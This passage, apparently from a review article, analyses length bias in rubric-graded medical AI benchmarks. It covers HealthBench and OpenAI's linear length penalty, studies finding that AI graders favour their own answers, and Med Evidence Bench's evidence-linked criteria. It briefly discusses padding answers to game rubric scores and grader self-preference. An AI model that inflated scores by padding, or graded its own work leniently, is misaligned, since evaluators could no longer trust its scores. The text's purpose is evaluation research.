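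GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 from repeating the test on 3,000 cases. Agreement between physicians on the same measure ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the grader's score reflects how often the physicians disagree with each other more than any weakness in GPT-4.1. That seems fair, because no grader can agree with two physicians who gave opposite verdicts.

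However, the check used only the 34 consensus criteria, and most criteria in a typical rubric are specific to one conversation. In the AI Overviews study, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were conversation-specific. The published macro-F1 doesn't measure how accurately GPT-4.1 grades these. GPT-4.1 may well be more accurate on them, since "mentions fluids to support the blood pressure" leaves less to interpretation than "hedges appropriately", but it may also be less accurate where a criterion depends on a detail of dosage.

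An average measure of agreement also cannot show whether the grader favours long answers. Suppose it graded one criterion on 100 long answers and 100 short ones, and its only errors were wrongly giving credit to 20 of the long answers and wrongly denying it to 20 of the short ones. It would agree with the physicians 80% of the time in both groups, even though every error favoured the long answers.

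Researchers could use the physicians' judgements to test whether GPT-4.1 gives unearned credit more often as answers get longer, by examining the cases where it and the physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found no significant link between an answer's length and how often physicians disagreed about it (p = 0.34). This is mildly reassuring about the physicians' consistency, but it doesn't show whether the AI grader tends to give too much credit or too little.

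Warner and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-5 mini as the grader because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. HealthBench scores from different graders may not be comparable, and each new grader could score long answers more or less favorably.

### A length effect on general scales

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues at Stanford, contains the largest recent measurement of length in medical AI grading, though its main subject is self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favour its own answers. The team took 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a medical search service, while caring for patients. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered every question and then graded the answers. Each model saw all eight answers to a question in random order and without names, scored them,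 and ranked them from best to worst.

On average, graders ranked their own model's answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders did. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a similar gain of 1.31 places, and with a gain of 0.59 in what the paper calls its rubric score. If this score is the 0 to 5 average that the study uses elsewhere, 0.59 is about 12% of the range. In 200 simulated consultations with an AI patient, the association with length was stronger, at 1.66 to 3.00 places per doubling.

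These rubric scores combine AI graders' marks from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Unlike HealthBench's grader, these graders had no physician-written list of facts for each question, and nothing told them which additions were relevant. Longer answers can also score higher on completeness, source quality and verifiability because they have room for more content and references.

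The result therefore cannot show that HealthBench's grader favours length. It comes from graders making the kind of general judgement that itemised criteria are meant to replace. Those graders also saw eight answers side by side, so they could mark one down for lacking what another contained, whereas HealthBench's grader sees one answer at a time. Even for general scales, the association does not separate the effect of useful detail from that of padding, because nobody varied the length of an answer while keeping its content the same. The researchers acknowledge this, and their physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete.

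For 100 questions, the researchers removed the five general scales and asked graders only for a ranking by overall quality. The rankings with and without the scales agreed on which answer was better in 91.5% of pairs, and self-preference was almost unchanged at 1.26 places. This supports the claim that adding five broad headings makes little difference. Ansari and colleagues conclude more broadly that designing rubrics is not an effective way to control self-preference, but they rely on the work of Pombal and colleagues for whether a list of specific criteria makes more difference.

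The paper also describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which long answers kept high scores even after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. HealthBench's rubrics seem very unlikely to allow that. A long, polished answer about knee pain would not contain an instruction to call an ambulance, and the grader would have to hallucinate one to award the 10 points.

### Length and itemised verdicts

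Pombal and colleagues tested AI graders on HealthBench's criteria. They had 12 models answer the conversations and grade the answers, then counted how often a grader passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. They had no physicians' verdicts, so they treated the majority vote of five large models as correct. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers on 8.3% of the criteria they had failed, compared with 5.4% for answers from unrelated models. This raised its HealthBench score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to how it graded the other models. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the two smallest graders, the advantage was nearly 11 points.

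Giving a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion therefore does not make a grader impartial. In a further test on a general benchmark, whose criteria a computer can check, itemised grading showed much less self-preference than pairwise comparison, but about the same amount as a single overall score. That score was the fraction of listed criteria that the answer had met, so the test does not show how itemised criteria compare with broad scales such as "completeness".

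Pombal and colleagues also divided each grader's own answers into four groups by length. On HealthBench, graders were 0.96 times as generous to their own answers as to those of unrelated models in the shortest quarter, and 1.10 times as generous in the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate. But this ratio measures favouritism towards a grader's own answers. It could rise even if long answers in general received no extra credit, and it could stay flat if every grader overrated all long answers equally. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference rose with length in the simulated consultations but fell with length in the single answers, so the connection between self-preference and length bias is not stable.

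Pombal and colleagues also found that graders were somewhat more likely to grade their own answers too leniently on negative criteria, with odds about 8% higher than on positive ones. If "is overly verbose" behaves like other negative criteria, a model that grades its own wordy answer will sometimes fail to penalize it. But the effect is small, and graders showed no extra self-preference on communication-quality criteria, which most likely include verbosity. The study did not test GPT-4.1 as a grader, so the size of its bias is unknown.

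Mahmoud and colleagues examined how graders give credit that an answer has not earned. They collected 53,447 verdicts of "met" that three stronger models had all rejected. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer did not state, and in 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the chest-pain example, a grader making the last kind of mistake might accept "stress can make symptoms worse" for a criterion that requires advice to sit down and rest.

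Such mistakes can help short answers more than long ones, because a grader can give unearned credit only for criteria that an answer has missed, and a short answer usually misses more. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 10% of missed criteria as met. In the chest-pain rubric, the short answer would gain 0.5 points on average from the 5-point criterion it missed, while the long answer, which met all the positive criteria, would gain nothing. Mistakes at a constant rate therefore narrow the gap between the two. They would favour the long answer only if the grader made them more often when the answer is long, perhaps because there is more text to misread.

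An experiment could establish whether GPT-4.1 gives answers credit for length alone. Researchers would take answers that miss certain criteria, add true sentences on the same subject that do not meet those criteria, and have physicians confirm that the missing content is still missing. If GPT-4.1 then marked more of the criteria as met, the added length would explain the difference. The experiment would require little beyond the physicians' time, since HealthBench already supplies the questions, the criteria and the grader's instructions.

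## OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI began deducting points from its models' HealthBench scores for long answers. The same month it released HealthBench Professional, a second rubric benchmark in which every user is a clinician. It applies the length adjustment to both benchmarks.

### 525 conversations with clinicians

OpenAI chose the 525 conversations from 15,079 that clinicians had held with AI models. According to *MDIA*, the clinicians came from 50 countries and 26 specialties. The clinician wants advice on a patient's care in 236 conversations, help with medical research in 147, and help with writing or documentation in 142. In 115 of the 525, the clinician follows up on an earlier request, for example by asking what the FODMAP diet is and then requesting a table of permitted foods. The model under test writes the next reply.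 An AI grader, GPT-5.4, then grades the reply using a rubric that physicians developed for that conversation, and OpenAI calculates the score as in HealthBench.

OpenAI made the set difficult on purpose. The Decoder reports that about a third of the conversations come from red teaming, in which physicians tried to find the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Scores on the benchmark are therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails in ordinary clinical use.

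*Position* (2026), a paper which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, sorted 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional by whether authoritative guidelines supported them, using an AI model and some manual checking. Guidelines supported 881 criteria, did not address 67, contradicted 28, and described the evidence as lacking or disputed for 9. The remaining 150 were not clinical and covered matters such as formatting or asking for context. Leaving those out, guidelines supported about 89% of the criteria. This partly answers the objection that HealthBench rests on expert opinion, at least for the newer benchmark. But a guideline can only confirm that a statement is sound, not that a particular clinician needed to read it, which is what matters for padding.

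OpenAI lists accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation among the qualities its health rubrics assess. Concision is not on the list, although a physician could include it under communication.

OpenAI also had physicians write replies to the same conversations, with unlimited time and access to the web. Graded on rubrics developed by other physicians, their replies scored 43.7 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version of the chatbot for medical work. Some of the points the physicians missed must reflect real omissions, and others probably reflect disagreement about what a good reply should contain. The length adjustment also affects the comparison.

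### A price for every character

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that HealthBench and HealthBench Professional can reward longer responses. OpenAI explains that a longer answer may contain more valuable information, but it also has more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and needless length makes it less useful to patients and clinicians. Developers could use long answers to "artificially increase scores" without improving a model in practice.

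To find out how much length was worth, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, which make a model write more or less. It then fitted a straight line for each benchmark, relating score to length. The slope of that line became the penalty:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (L − 2,000) / 500

Here L is the length of the answer in characters and k is the number of points deducted for each additional 500 characters. An answer of 2,000 characters, or a little over 300 English words, keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points, and shorter ones gain them at the same rate. The value of k is 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for the original HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard.

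The adjusted score in effect estimates what a model would have scored if it had written 2,000 characters. A neutral length of 3,000 would raise every score on HealthBench Professional by 2.94 points, leaving the ranking and the gaps between models unchanged. The adjustment affects those gaps only through its slope.

Using verbosity settings was sensible because it compares each model with itself. OpenAI changed the length deliberately, whereas in the Chatbot Arena and MedArena votes length varied naturally, and longer answers might have been responses to harder questions. However, a model that writes more also includes more facts and warnings, so the slope measures the combined effect of useful content and padding, and the adjustment deducts both.

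The table shows the results for OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 onwards. Lengths are averages in characters.

| Model | HealthBench: raw | Length | Adjusted | Professional: raw | Length | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
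| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which use the same four penalties.

### GPT-5.1 goes from first place to last

GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score of the five models in the April card, at 64.2. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, 2,222 above the neutral length, so the adjustment subtracts 2.99 × 2,222 / 500, or 13.3 points. That leaves it with 50.9, the lowest adjusted score of the five.

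This result depends on the accuracy of the slope. GPT-5.1's raw score was only 1.1 points above GPT-5's, and it used 1,318 more characters. It would keep its lead over GPT-5 only if 500 characters were worth less than 0.42 points. OpenAI's estimate of 2.99 would have to be about seven times too high, which is hard to believe. GPT-5.1's last place is less certain. It would overtake GPT-5.4 if the true value were below 2.18, about 27% lower than the estimate, and the system card gives no margin of error for the slope. It seems safe to conclude that GPT-5.1 owed its first place to length, but not that it was the worst of the five.

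The physicians' score of 43.7 is almost certainly length-adjusted too, because the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the launch chart that The Decoder reproduced are identical to their length-adjusted scores in the system card. If the physicians' replies averaged 1,000 characters, the adjustment would have added 2.9 points to a raw score of 40.8. Their gap to GPT-5.4 would then be 11.1 points before the adjustment and 4.4 after it. If their replies were as long as GPT-5.4's, the gap would be 4.4 points with or without the adjustment. The average length of the physicians' replies is therefore needed to work out how much of the models' lead over them is associated with length.

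Small errors in reported length also change the adjusted score. OpenAI's April card gives GPT-5.5's average length on HealthBench Professional as 3,818 characters in the table and 3,893 in the text below it. The first figure gives an adjusted score of about 51.9, which matches the published 51.8 within rounding, and the second gives 51.6, so the table is probably right. The text of OpenAI's July card gives a third figure, 3,813. None of these differences changes the order of the models.

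### What another sentence has to earn

The length adjustment affects whether a developer should want a model to add a sentence that might meet a criterion. Without the adjustment, a true but useless sentence lowers the score only if a negative criterion applies to it. With the adjustment, the added length also lowers the score. The table shows the penalty for a 150-character sentence and how likely the sentence must be to meet a 5-point criterion to offset that penalty, on a rubric with 25 positive points.

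| Benchmark | Cost in points out of 100 | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.44 | 2.2% |
| HealthBench | 0.90 | 4.5% |
| HealthBench Hard | 1.18 | 5.9% |

These chances are low. For example, the stock advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist, with its assumed 10% chance of earning 5 points and 2% chance of losing 5, raises the expected score by 1.6 points before the adjustment. If the advice is 150 characters long, it still raises the expected score after the adjustment, by 0.7 points on HealthBench and 0.4 on HealthBench Hard. With half those chances, it would add 0.8 points before the adjustment. After the adjustment, it would lower the expected score on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard but still raise it on the other two benchmarks.

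The penalty therefore discourages indiscriminate padding more than informed guessing. Simply making a model wordier does not raise its adjusted score on average, because the slope is meant to cancel the gain from length. But a developer who has studied many rubrics can find sentences that meet criteria more often than average, and adding those still raises the score.

The same is true of the chest-pain answers. The short one has roughly 180 characters and the long one 1,200. Both are below HealthBench's neutral length, so they receive bonuses of 10.9 and 4.8 points. Both had full marks under the first rubric, which had three criteria, so the adjustment puts the short answer 6.1 points ahead. That seems right for a patient who has no time to read about diet. Under the later rubric, the long answer without its opening promise scored 100% and the short one 80%, because only the long one met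 the criterion of mentioning that chest pain has many causes, which it did in one sentence. The adjustment reduces that lead from 20 points to about 14.

Adding those five words would gain the short answer 20 points and lose it 0.2 for length. The adjusted score is highest when a model names every listed item in as few words as possible, a style that may suit a busy clinician but not a frightened patient who needs an explanation.

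### Why length costs so little on HealthBench Consensus

The length penalty per 500 characters is 15 times as large on HealthBench as on HealthBench Consensus. One explanation, favorable to the consensus criteria, is that they are better chosen. They describe general behaviour, such as sending an emergency patient to hospital or asking for missing information. A model that already does these things would gain nothing from another paragraph, whereas a longer answer could meet more of the criteria in a rubric that lists many specific facts.

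The other explanation is that the models already earn almost all the points. Their raw scores on HealthBench Consensus are around 96, so longer answers could hardly raise them even if the criteria were easy to meet by padding. Dividing each penalty by the points that models typically miss is one way to compare the two explanations. The table uses the average raw scores of the five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

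| Benchmark | Average raw score | Points missed | Penalty per 500 characters, as a share of points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 60.4 | 39.6 | 7.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 37.2 | 62.8 | 6.2% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.7 | 4.3 | 4.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.6 | 48.4 | 3.0% |

An extra 500 characters recover 4.7% of the missed points on HealthBench Consensus and 7.6% on HealthBench. These shares differ by a factor of 1.6, compared with 15 for the length penalties. Most of the difference in penalties seems to come from the ceiling on scores, and better criteria may explain the rest. The calculation is rough because OpenAI may have estimated the slopes on other models and some of the missed points may be impossible to win at any length.

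HealthBench Consensus resists padding partly because it hardly separates current models. Every OpenAI model from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra has a raw score between 94.7 and 96.4. To test whether this ceiling or the criteria themselves explain the resistance, researchers could take an older or smaller model that misses many of the consensus criteria and run it at several verbosity settings. If its score rose steeply with length, the ceiling would be the explanation, and if it stayed flat, the criteria would be.

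HealthBench Professional has the smallest penalty relative to the points that models miss, and models have plenty of room to improve on it. Its criteria may be harder to meet by writing more. But its answers are also longer to begin with, averaging more than 3,300 characters for all five models, and adding text may help less when an answer is already long.

### One straight line for every model

That last possibility conflicts with the formula, which deducts the same amount per character however long the answer is. An answer usually gives its main advice early, and later paragraphs are more likely to contain minor points. If going from 1,500 to 2,000 characters adds 5 points to a raw HealthBench score, and going from 4,000 to 4,500 adds only 1, the formula still deducts 2.99 points in both cases. A model that writes very long answers then loses more points to the deduction than it gained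 from the extra length.

The adjustment works quite well as an incentive, because a model would do best by stopping where another 500 characters would add less than 2.99 points. It is less satisfactory as a measurement, since GPT-5.1's deduction of 13.3 points may be larger than the advantage it had from length. The developers of MDIA, an AI system that they tested on HealthBench Professional, argue that someone should check with clinicians how quality changes with length and whether the effect levels off. In AlpacaEval's length control, the effect of length already levels off.

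The slope also comes from OpenAI's models alone, and other companies' models may gain more or less from longer answers. For example, a model might score 55 on HealthBench Professional with answers of 4,000 characters but gain only 0.5 points for every additional 500 characters. It would score 53 with answers of 2,000 characters. The formula deducts 5.9 points from its 55 and gives it 49.1, so it loses 3.9 points more than it gained from the extra length. Conversely, a model whose longer answers are unusually rich in relevant facts would keep some of its length advantage after the adjustment. Running the same verbosity experiment on models from Anthropic and Google would show whether this matters in practice.

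Slopes can go out of date too. OpenAI has used the same four penalties since April, although its models have improved greatly on HealthBench Professional. If an extra 500 characters always recovers about 3% of the missed points, it would add only about 0.97 points for GPT-6 Astra, which misses 31.8. Its adjusted score would then be 65.9 rather than 64.7. The difference is modest, but it will grow if raw scores keep rising and answers stay above 3,000 characters.

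### What the penalty takes from useful answers

*MDIA* also objects that the penalty applies to references, caveats, patient-specific contraindications, and explanations of the reasoning. Five references of 150 characters each would lower a HealthBench Professional score by 2.2 points if they counted towards the length. References let a clinician check an answer, and OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for Clinicians partly for its citations. MDIA's developers suggest leaving references and supplementary material out of the count when they make an answer easier to check without changing its substance. This would be reasonable, but without a strict definition of a reference, developers would move ordinary text into the exempt part.

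Some of this penalty cancels out in a ranking. When a clinician asks for a full table of permitted foods, every model has to give a long answer, so every model loses points. The adjustment affects the ranking only when one model writes more than another on the same task. A high average length on HealthBench Professional is therefore not a disadvantage by itself.

The length adjustment penalizes useful content that the rubric does not mention. For example, telling the man with chest pain to unlock his front door for the ambulance crew is good advice. If no physician thought of it when writing the criteria, including it leaves the raw score unchanged but lowers the adjusted score by about 0.3 points on HealthBench. Training a model on adjusted scores would therefore teach it to leave out whatever rubrics tend to omit.

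A physician can prevent the worst of this by writing criteria for essential warnings. An answer that omits a warning about kidney disease would then lose far more points than it gains by being shorter. Any correction for length also discourages hedges, which physicians can protect in the same way.

### The bonus for short answers

The formula is linear in both directions, so shortening an answer raises its adjusted score if its raw score stays the same. GPT-5.5's answers on HealthBench Hard averaged 2,289 characters and had a raw score of 33.8. Cutting 2,000 characters from each answer would add 15.7 points to the adjusted score, so the model could lose 46% of its raw score and still have the same adjusted score. Under the published formula, an empty reply would receive 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard and 12.0 on HealthBench, minus any points deducted under negative criteria.

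Developers are unlikely to submit empty replies, but a reply that only says "please see a doctor" is almost as short. It would lose rubric points on an urgent question for what it leaves out, but on a difficult question where long answers also score poorly, the length bonus could make up for much of the loss. A simple remedy would be to stop the bonus at some minimum length, or to give it only to answers that meet the most important criteria.

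The bonus for shorter answers turns a decline into an improvement in one of OpenAI's results. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score, which uses only the physicians' criteria, was 31.1, or 2.7 points below GPT-5.5's. Its answers were also 538 characters shorter, which is worth 4.2 points, so its adjusted score was 1.6 points higher. OpenAI describes this as improved performance, a claim that depends entirely on the slope of the adjustment being right. The description may be fair, because saying nearly as much in three quarters of the space is an improvement for most readers.

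On the original HealthBench, the raw score fell from 63.1 for GPT-5 to 56.9 for GPT-6 Astra over more than a year, while the length-adjusted score rose from 57.7 to 58.3. OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling for the strongest models, where further differences mean little, and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress. OpenAI also says that gains on the newer benchmark have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better.

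On HealthBench Professional, the conclusion is the same with or without the adjustment. GPT-6 Astra is 17.2 points ahead of GPT-5 by raw score and 18.5 points ahead by adjusted score, and its answers are 431 characters shorter. It also leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about 4 points on both measures, with answers of nearly the same length. Padding cannot explain these gains, but they could come partly from models getting better at predicting what physicians put in rubrics, which a length penalty is not designed to detect.

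OpenAI says it does not include details of the length penalty in its models' prompts. The penalty could still affect answer length through training, since the people who train the models know how OpenAI will score them. Average length on HealthBench had fallen to 2,275 characters with GPT-5.4 before OpenAI announced the adjustment in its April card, so the trend towards shorter answers may have other causes.

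### Comparing scores from different sources

Other researchers have begun to use the adjusted score. *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark project on inclusive healthcare, reports it for HealthBench Professional, following OpenAI's procedure. MDIA's developers gave their system a length limit with the penalty in mind.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, gives adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused to answer, Opus 5 answered in its place, so the 58.1 is a combined score for the two models. OpenAI later found a misconfiguration in its tests and on 22 September corrected GPT-6 Astra's score in the system card to 64.7.

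OpenAI ran every model through the same procedure, which makes these numbers more comparable than scores that each company calculates for itself. But OpenAI also wrote the benchmark, estimated the slope and supplied the grader. The AI graders that Pombal and colleagues tested on HealthBench tended to favour their own answers. They did not test GPT-5.4, but its grades for other OpenAI models should be checked independently.

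Scores reported elsewhere can also differ because of the choice of grader and how much of the conversation the model sees. MDIA's final version scored 62.7 when graded by GPT-5.4 and 65.9 when graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some evaluation software passes on only the clinician's last message, so a model may be asked for a table without being told what the table is about. When MDIA's developers passed on the whole conversation, their system's score rose from 61.0 to 66.0 with Gemini as the grader. This increase is larger than the change the length adjustment makes to the scores of most of OpenAI's models.

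Researchers also have to treat negative scores consistently. OpenAI uses unclipped scores for the Claude comparison, so results below zero stay negative. If a model scores 80 on one conversation and −20 on another, its average is 30 without clipping, but 40 if the evaluator first raises the negative score to zero. Clipping each answer also weakens the length penalty, because the penalty can't lower the score of a long answer that is already at zero.

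Readers can't tell from an adjusted score alone how much the adjustment changed a model's position. OpenAI publishes raw scores and average lengths for its own models, but its announcement gives only adjusted scores for Claude and Gemini. Claude Opus 5's raw score would be 59.3 if its answers averaged 3,000 characters and 65.2 if they averaged 5,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score is 64.1, so at the longer length Opus 5 would have met more of the physicians' criteria than Sol did.

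## Med Evidence Bench: criteria tied to sources, and a test of length

OpenAI estimated its length penalties on its own models and gave no margin of error. A Chinese team has run a similar experiment on models from two other companies and reported confidence intervals. The experiment is part of Med Evidence Bench, a benchmark whose rules address several weaknesses of earlier rubrics.

Zhao, Yang, Gu and colleagues describe Med Evidence Bench in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. The benchmark has 1,536 items, all in Chinese. Of these, 319 are multiple-choice questions about guidelines, and all ten tested models scored at least 97.5% on them. Another 852 are standardised scenarios, which ask a clinical question and supply only the facts needed to answer it. The remaining 365 are real-world scenarios, which present a full laboratory report without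 naming the patient's problem, so the model has to work out which results matter.

Fourteen clinicians from seven hospitals wrote or checked the 6,411 criteria. Every criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a specific version of a guideline, textbook or similar document. The clinicians also confirmed that the passage applied to the patient in the scenario, for example that it covered the patient's age and the test method used. Most of HealthBench Professional's criteria have only general support from guidelines.

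Tying criteria to specific facts probably makes an AI grader less dependent on how good an answer sounds. *When Rubrics Fail* tested rubrics on pairs of correct and false medical answers. On the hardest pairs, detailed rubrics scored 0.792 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.662 when the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts. In Lin's study of school examinations, graders who had the official answer but no criteria were as reliable as graders who had both. Without the official answer, their reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 and they gave scores 7.4 percentage points higher.

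### One behaviour per criterion, one score per claim

Each criterion in Med Evidence Bench describes a single expected or prohibited behaviour, so the grader never has to decide whether meeting half of a requirement is enough. This removes the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found, which was passing an answer that met only part of a criterion. The rules also forbid scoring the same claim twice within an item. HealthBench did this when it both withheld 10 points and deducted 10 for a missing call for help. A criterion's weight depends on its clinical importance and the harm an error could do, not on the length or phrasing of the expected answer.

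Irrelevant text does not lower the raw score, however, because answers lose points only for safety-critical errors. For example, adding six sentences about diet and exercise to an answer about chest pain would leave its raw score unchanged.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Another rule deals with overconfidence. The clinicians matched the wording of each criterion to the certainty of the evidence, distinguishing "suggestive of", "should be considered", "highly suspicious for" and "diagnostic of". Then, if an answer contains any of the safety-critical errors listed for its item, it scores zero:

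score = (points earned in answers without a safety-critical error) / (points available in all items)

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with fatty liver disease has blood results that give a high FIB-4 index, a number calculated from her age, two liver enzymes and her platelet count. A high value suggests advanced scarring of the liver, but it takes further tests to confirm it. One answer tells her that the result suggests advanced scarring, and the other tells her that she has it. An invented rubric might score them like this:

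| Criterion | Points | Careful answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the index correctly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says that the result suggests advanced scarring | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends a scan of liver stiffness | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| States the rule for reading the index and names its source | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total before the safety check | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Presents conditional evidence as a definite diagnosis | veto | no | yes |
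| Score | | 75% | 0% |

The confident answer loses 6 points for overstating the result and the other 9 to the veto. Zhao and colleagues include presenting conditional evidence as a definite diagnosis among the safety-critical errors, although each item has its own list of these errors.

The wording rule can also penalise needless hedging. If a biopsy had already shown advanced scarring, the criterion could require "diagnostic of", and an answer that called scarring one possibility would fail. Length control cannot detect such hedging, and a stock hedge is less likely to pass this rule than HealthBench's general criterion.

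*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a general scale from 1 to 5. An answer scores 1 for false certainty and 4 for confidence in proportion to the evidence. To score 5, it must separate established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions and explain the main sources of uncertainty. Using the same scale for every question saves a lot of work, but each grader has to judge how strong the evidence is, and requiring extra explanation for a 5 may favour longer answers.

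Such a check seems necessary. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one study in which language models prioritized decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and another in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

The wording rule only works if the grader notices small differences in phrasing. A lenient grader might accept "you have advanced scarring" as meeting "says that the result suggests advanced scarring", because the stronger claim seems to include the weaker one. The rule also applies to individual medical claims, not an answer's general tone, so the opening promise in the long chest-pain answer would not lower the score unless a clinician had listed it as an error.

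### How much the veto deters

The real-world scenarios have 715 safety criteria, and the models avoided 95.5% of the available penalty points on average. If every criterion carried the same penalty, the average model made about 32 safety-critical errors. If each error was also in a different answer, about 9% of the model's answers scored zero.

A veto makes risky additions less worthwhile. The stock advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist raised the expected HealthBench score by 1.6 percentage points. If its 2% chance of a penalty were instead a 2% chance of a veto, it would add only 0.8 percentage points to an answer that had already earned 15 of 25 points. It would still add 1.6 to an answer that had earned 5 of 25, because a veto would remove fewer points. Models averaged only 29% in the real-world scenarios, so for now the veto does little to deter guessing, and it does nothing to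 deter padding with harmless true statements.

The veto, like HealthBench's penalties, covers only errors that a clinician foresaw. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that there are "essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice". *When Rubrics Fail* tested this limit on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark by inserting one error, such as unwarranted certainty or a wrong dose, into an otherwise unchanged answer. The score often stayed the same. Writing criteria for known types of error improved detection, but those criteria also flagged some of the original answers. Zhao and colleagues accept that their high safety scores mean only that the listed errors were uncommon.

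Presentation can influence a veto too. *ProMedical* (2026), which has its own safety veto for medical answers, compared how well several models detected violations. One missed about half of them. Another raised many false alarms, which the researchers attribute to the model confusing safety with fluent writing.

### Concise, normal and detailed answers

To measure the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues randomly selected a third of the open-ended items (284 standardised and 122 real-world scenarios). They gave these 406 scenarios to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max with three instructions: to interpret the report "concisely but completely", to interpret it, or to interpret it in detail. The median length of DeepSeek's answers grew from 505.5 characters with the concise instruction to 1,904.5 with the detailed one, and that of Qwen's answers grew from 823.5 to 2,518.5.

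Scores rose with length for both models. The researchers fitted a straight line through the three average scores for each combination of model and scenario type. The table gives the slopes in points out of 100 per 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Standardised scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.4) | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0) | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.3) |

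The average gain is 0.058 per 1,000 characters on the benchmark's 0-to-1 scale, or about 5.8 points out of 100. All four intervals exclude zero, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. But three data points are too few to show whether it levels off in very long answers.

The team then adjusted every model's answers with this average slope:

adjusted score = max(0, raw score − 0.0000575 × (L − L₀))

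L is the length of the answer in characters, and L₀ is the reference length, the median over all ten models' ordinary answers. This median is 1,151 characters for standardised scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. An answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero however short it is. As with OpenAI's formula, an empty reply would otherwise earn a bonus, here 6.6 points in the standardised scenarios and 9.9 in the real-world ones.

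The table shows the results in points out of 100, with average lengths in characters.

| Model | Standardised: length | Raw | Adjusted | Real-world: length | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,173 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 1,467 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 2,503 | 25.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,655 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 2,059 | 21.3 | 19.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 1,448 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
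| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,291 | 37.8 | 37.6 | 2,301 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 749 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 1,217 | 31.3 | 34.1 |
| OpenEvidence | 1,488 | 36.3 | 35.2 | 2,178 | 44.7 | 42.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 880 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 1,431 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 676 | 31.8 | 34.6 | 1,816 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| Spark X2 | 1,320 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 1,586 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

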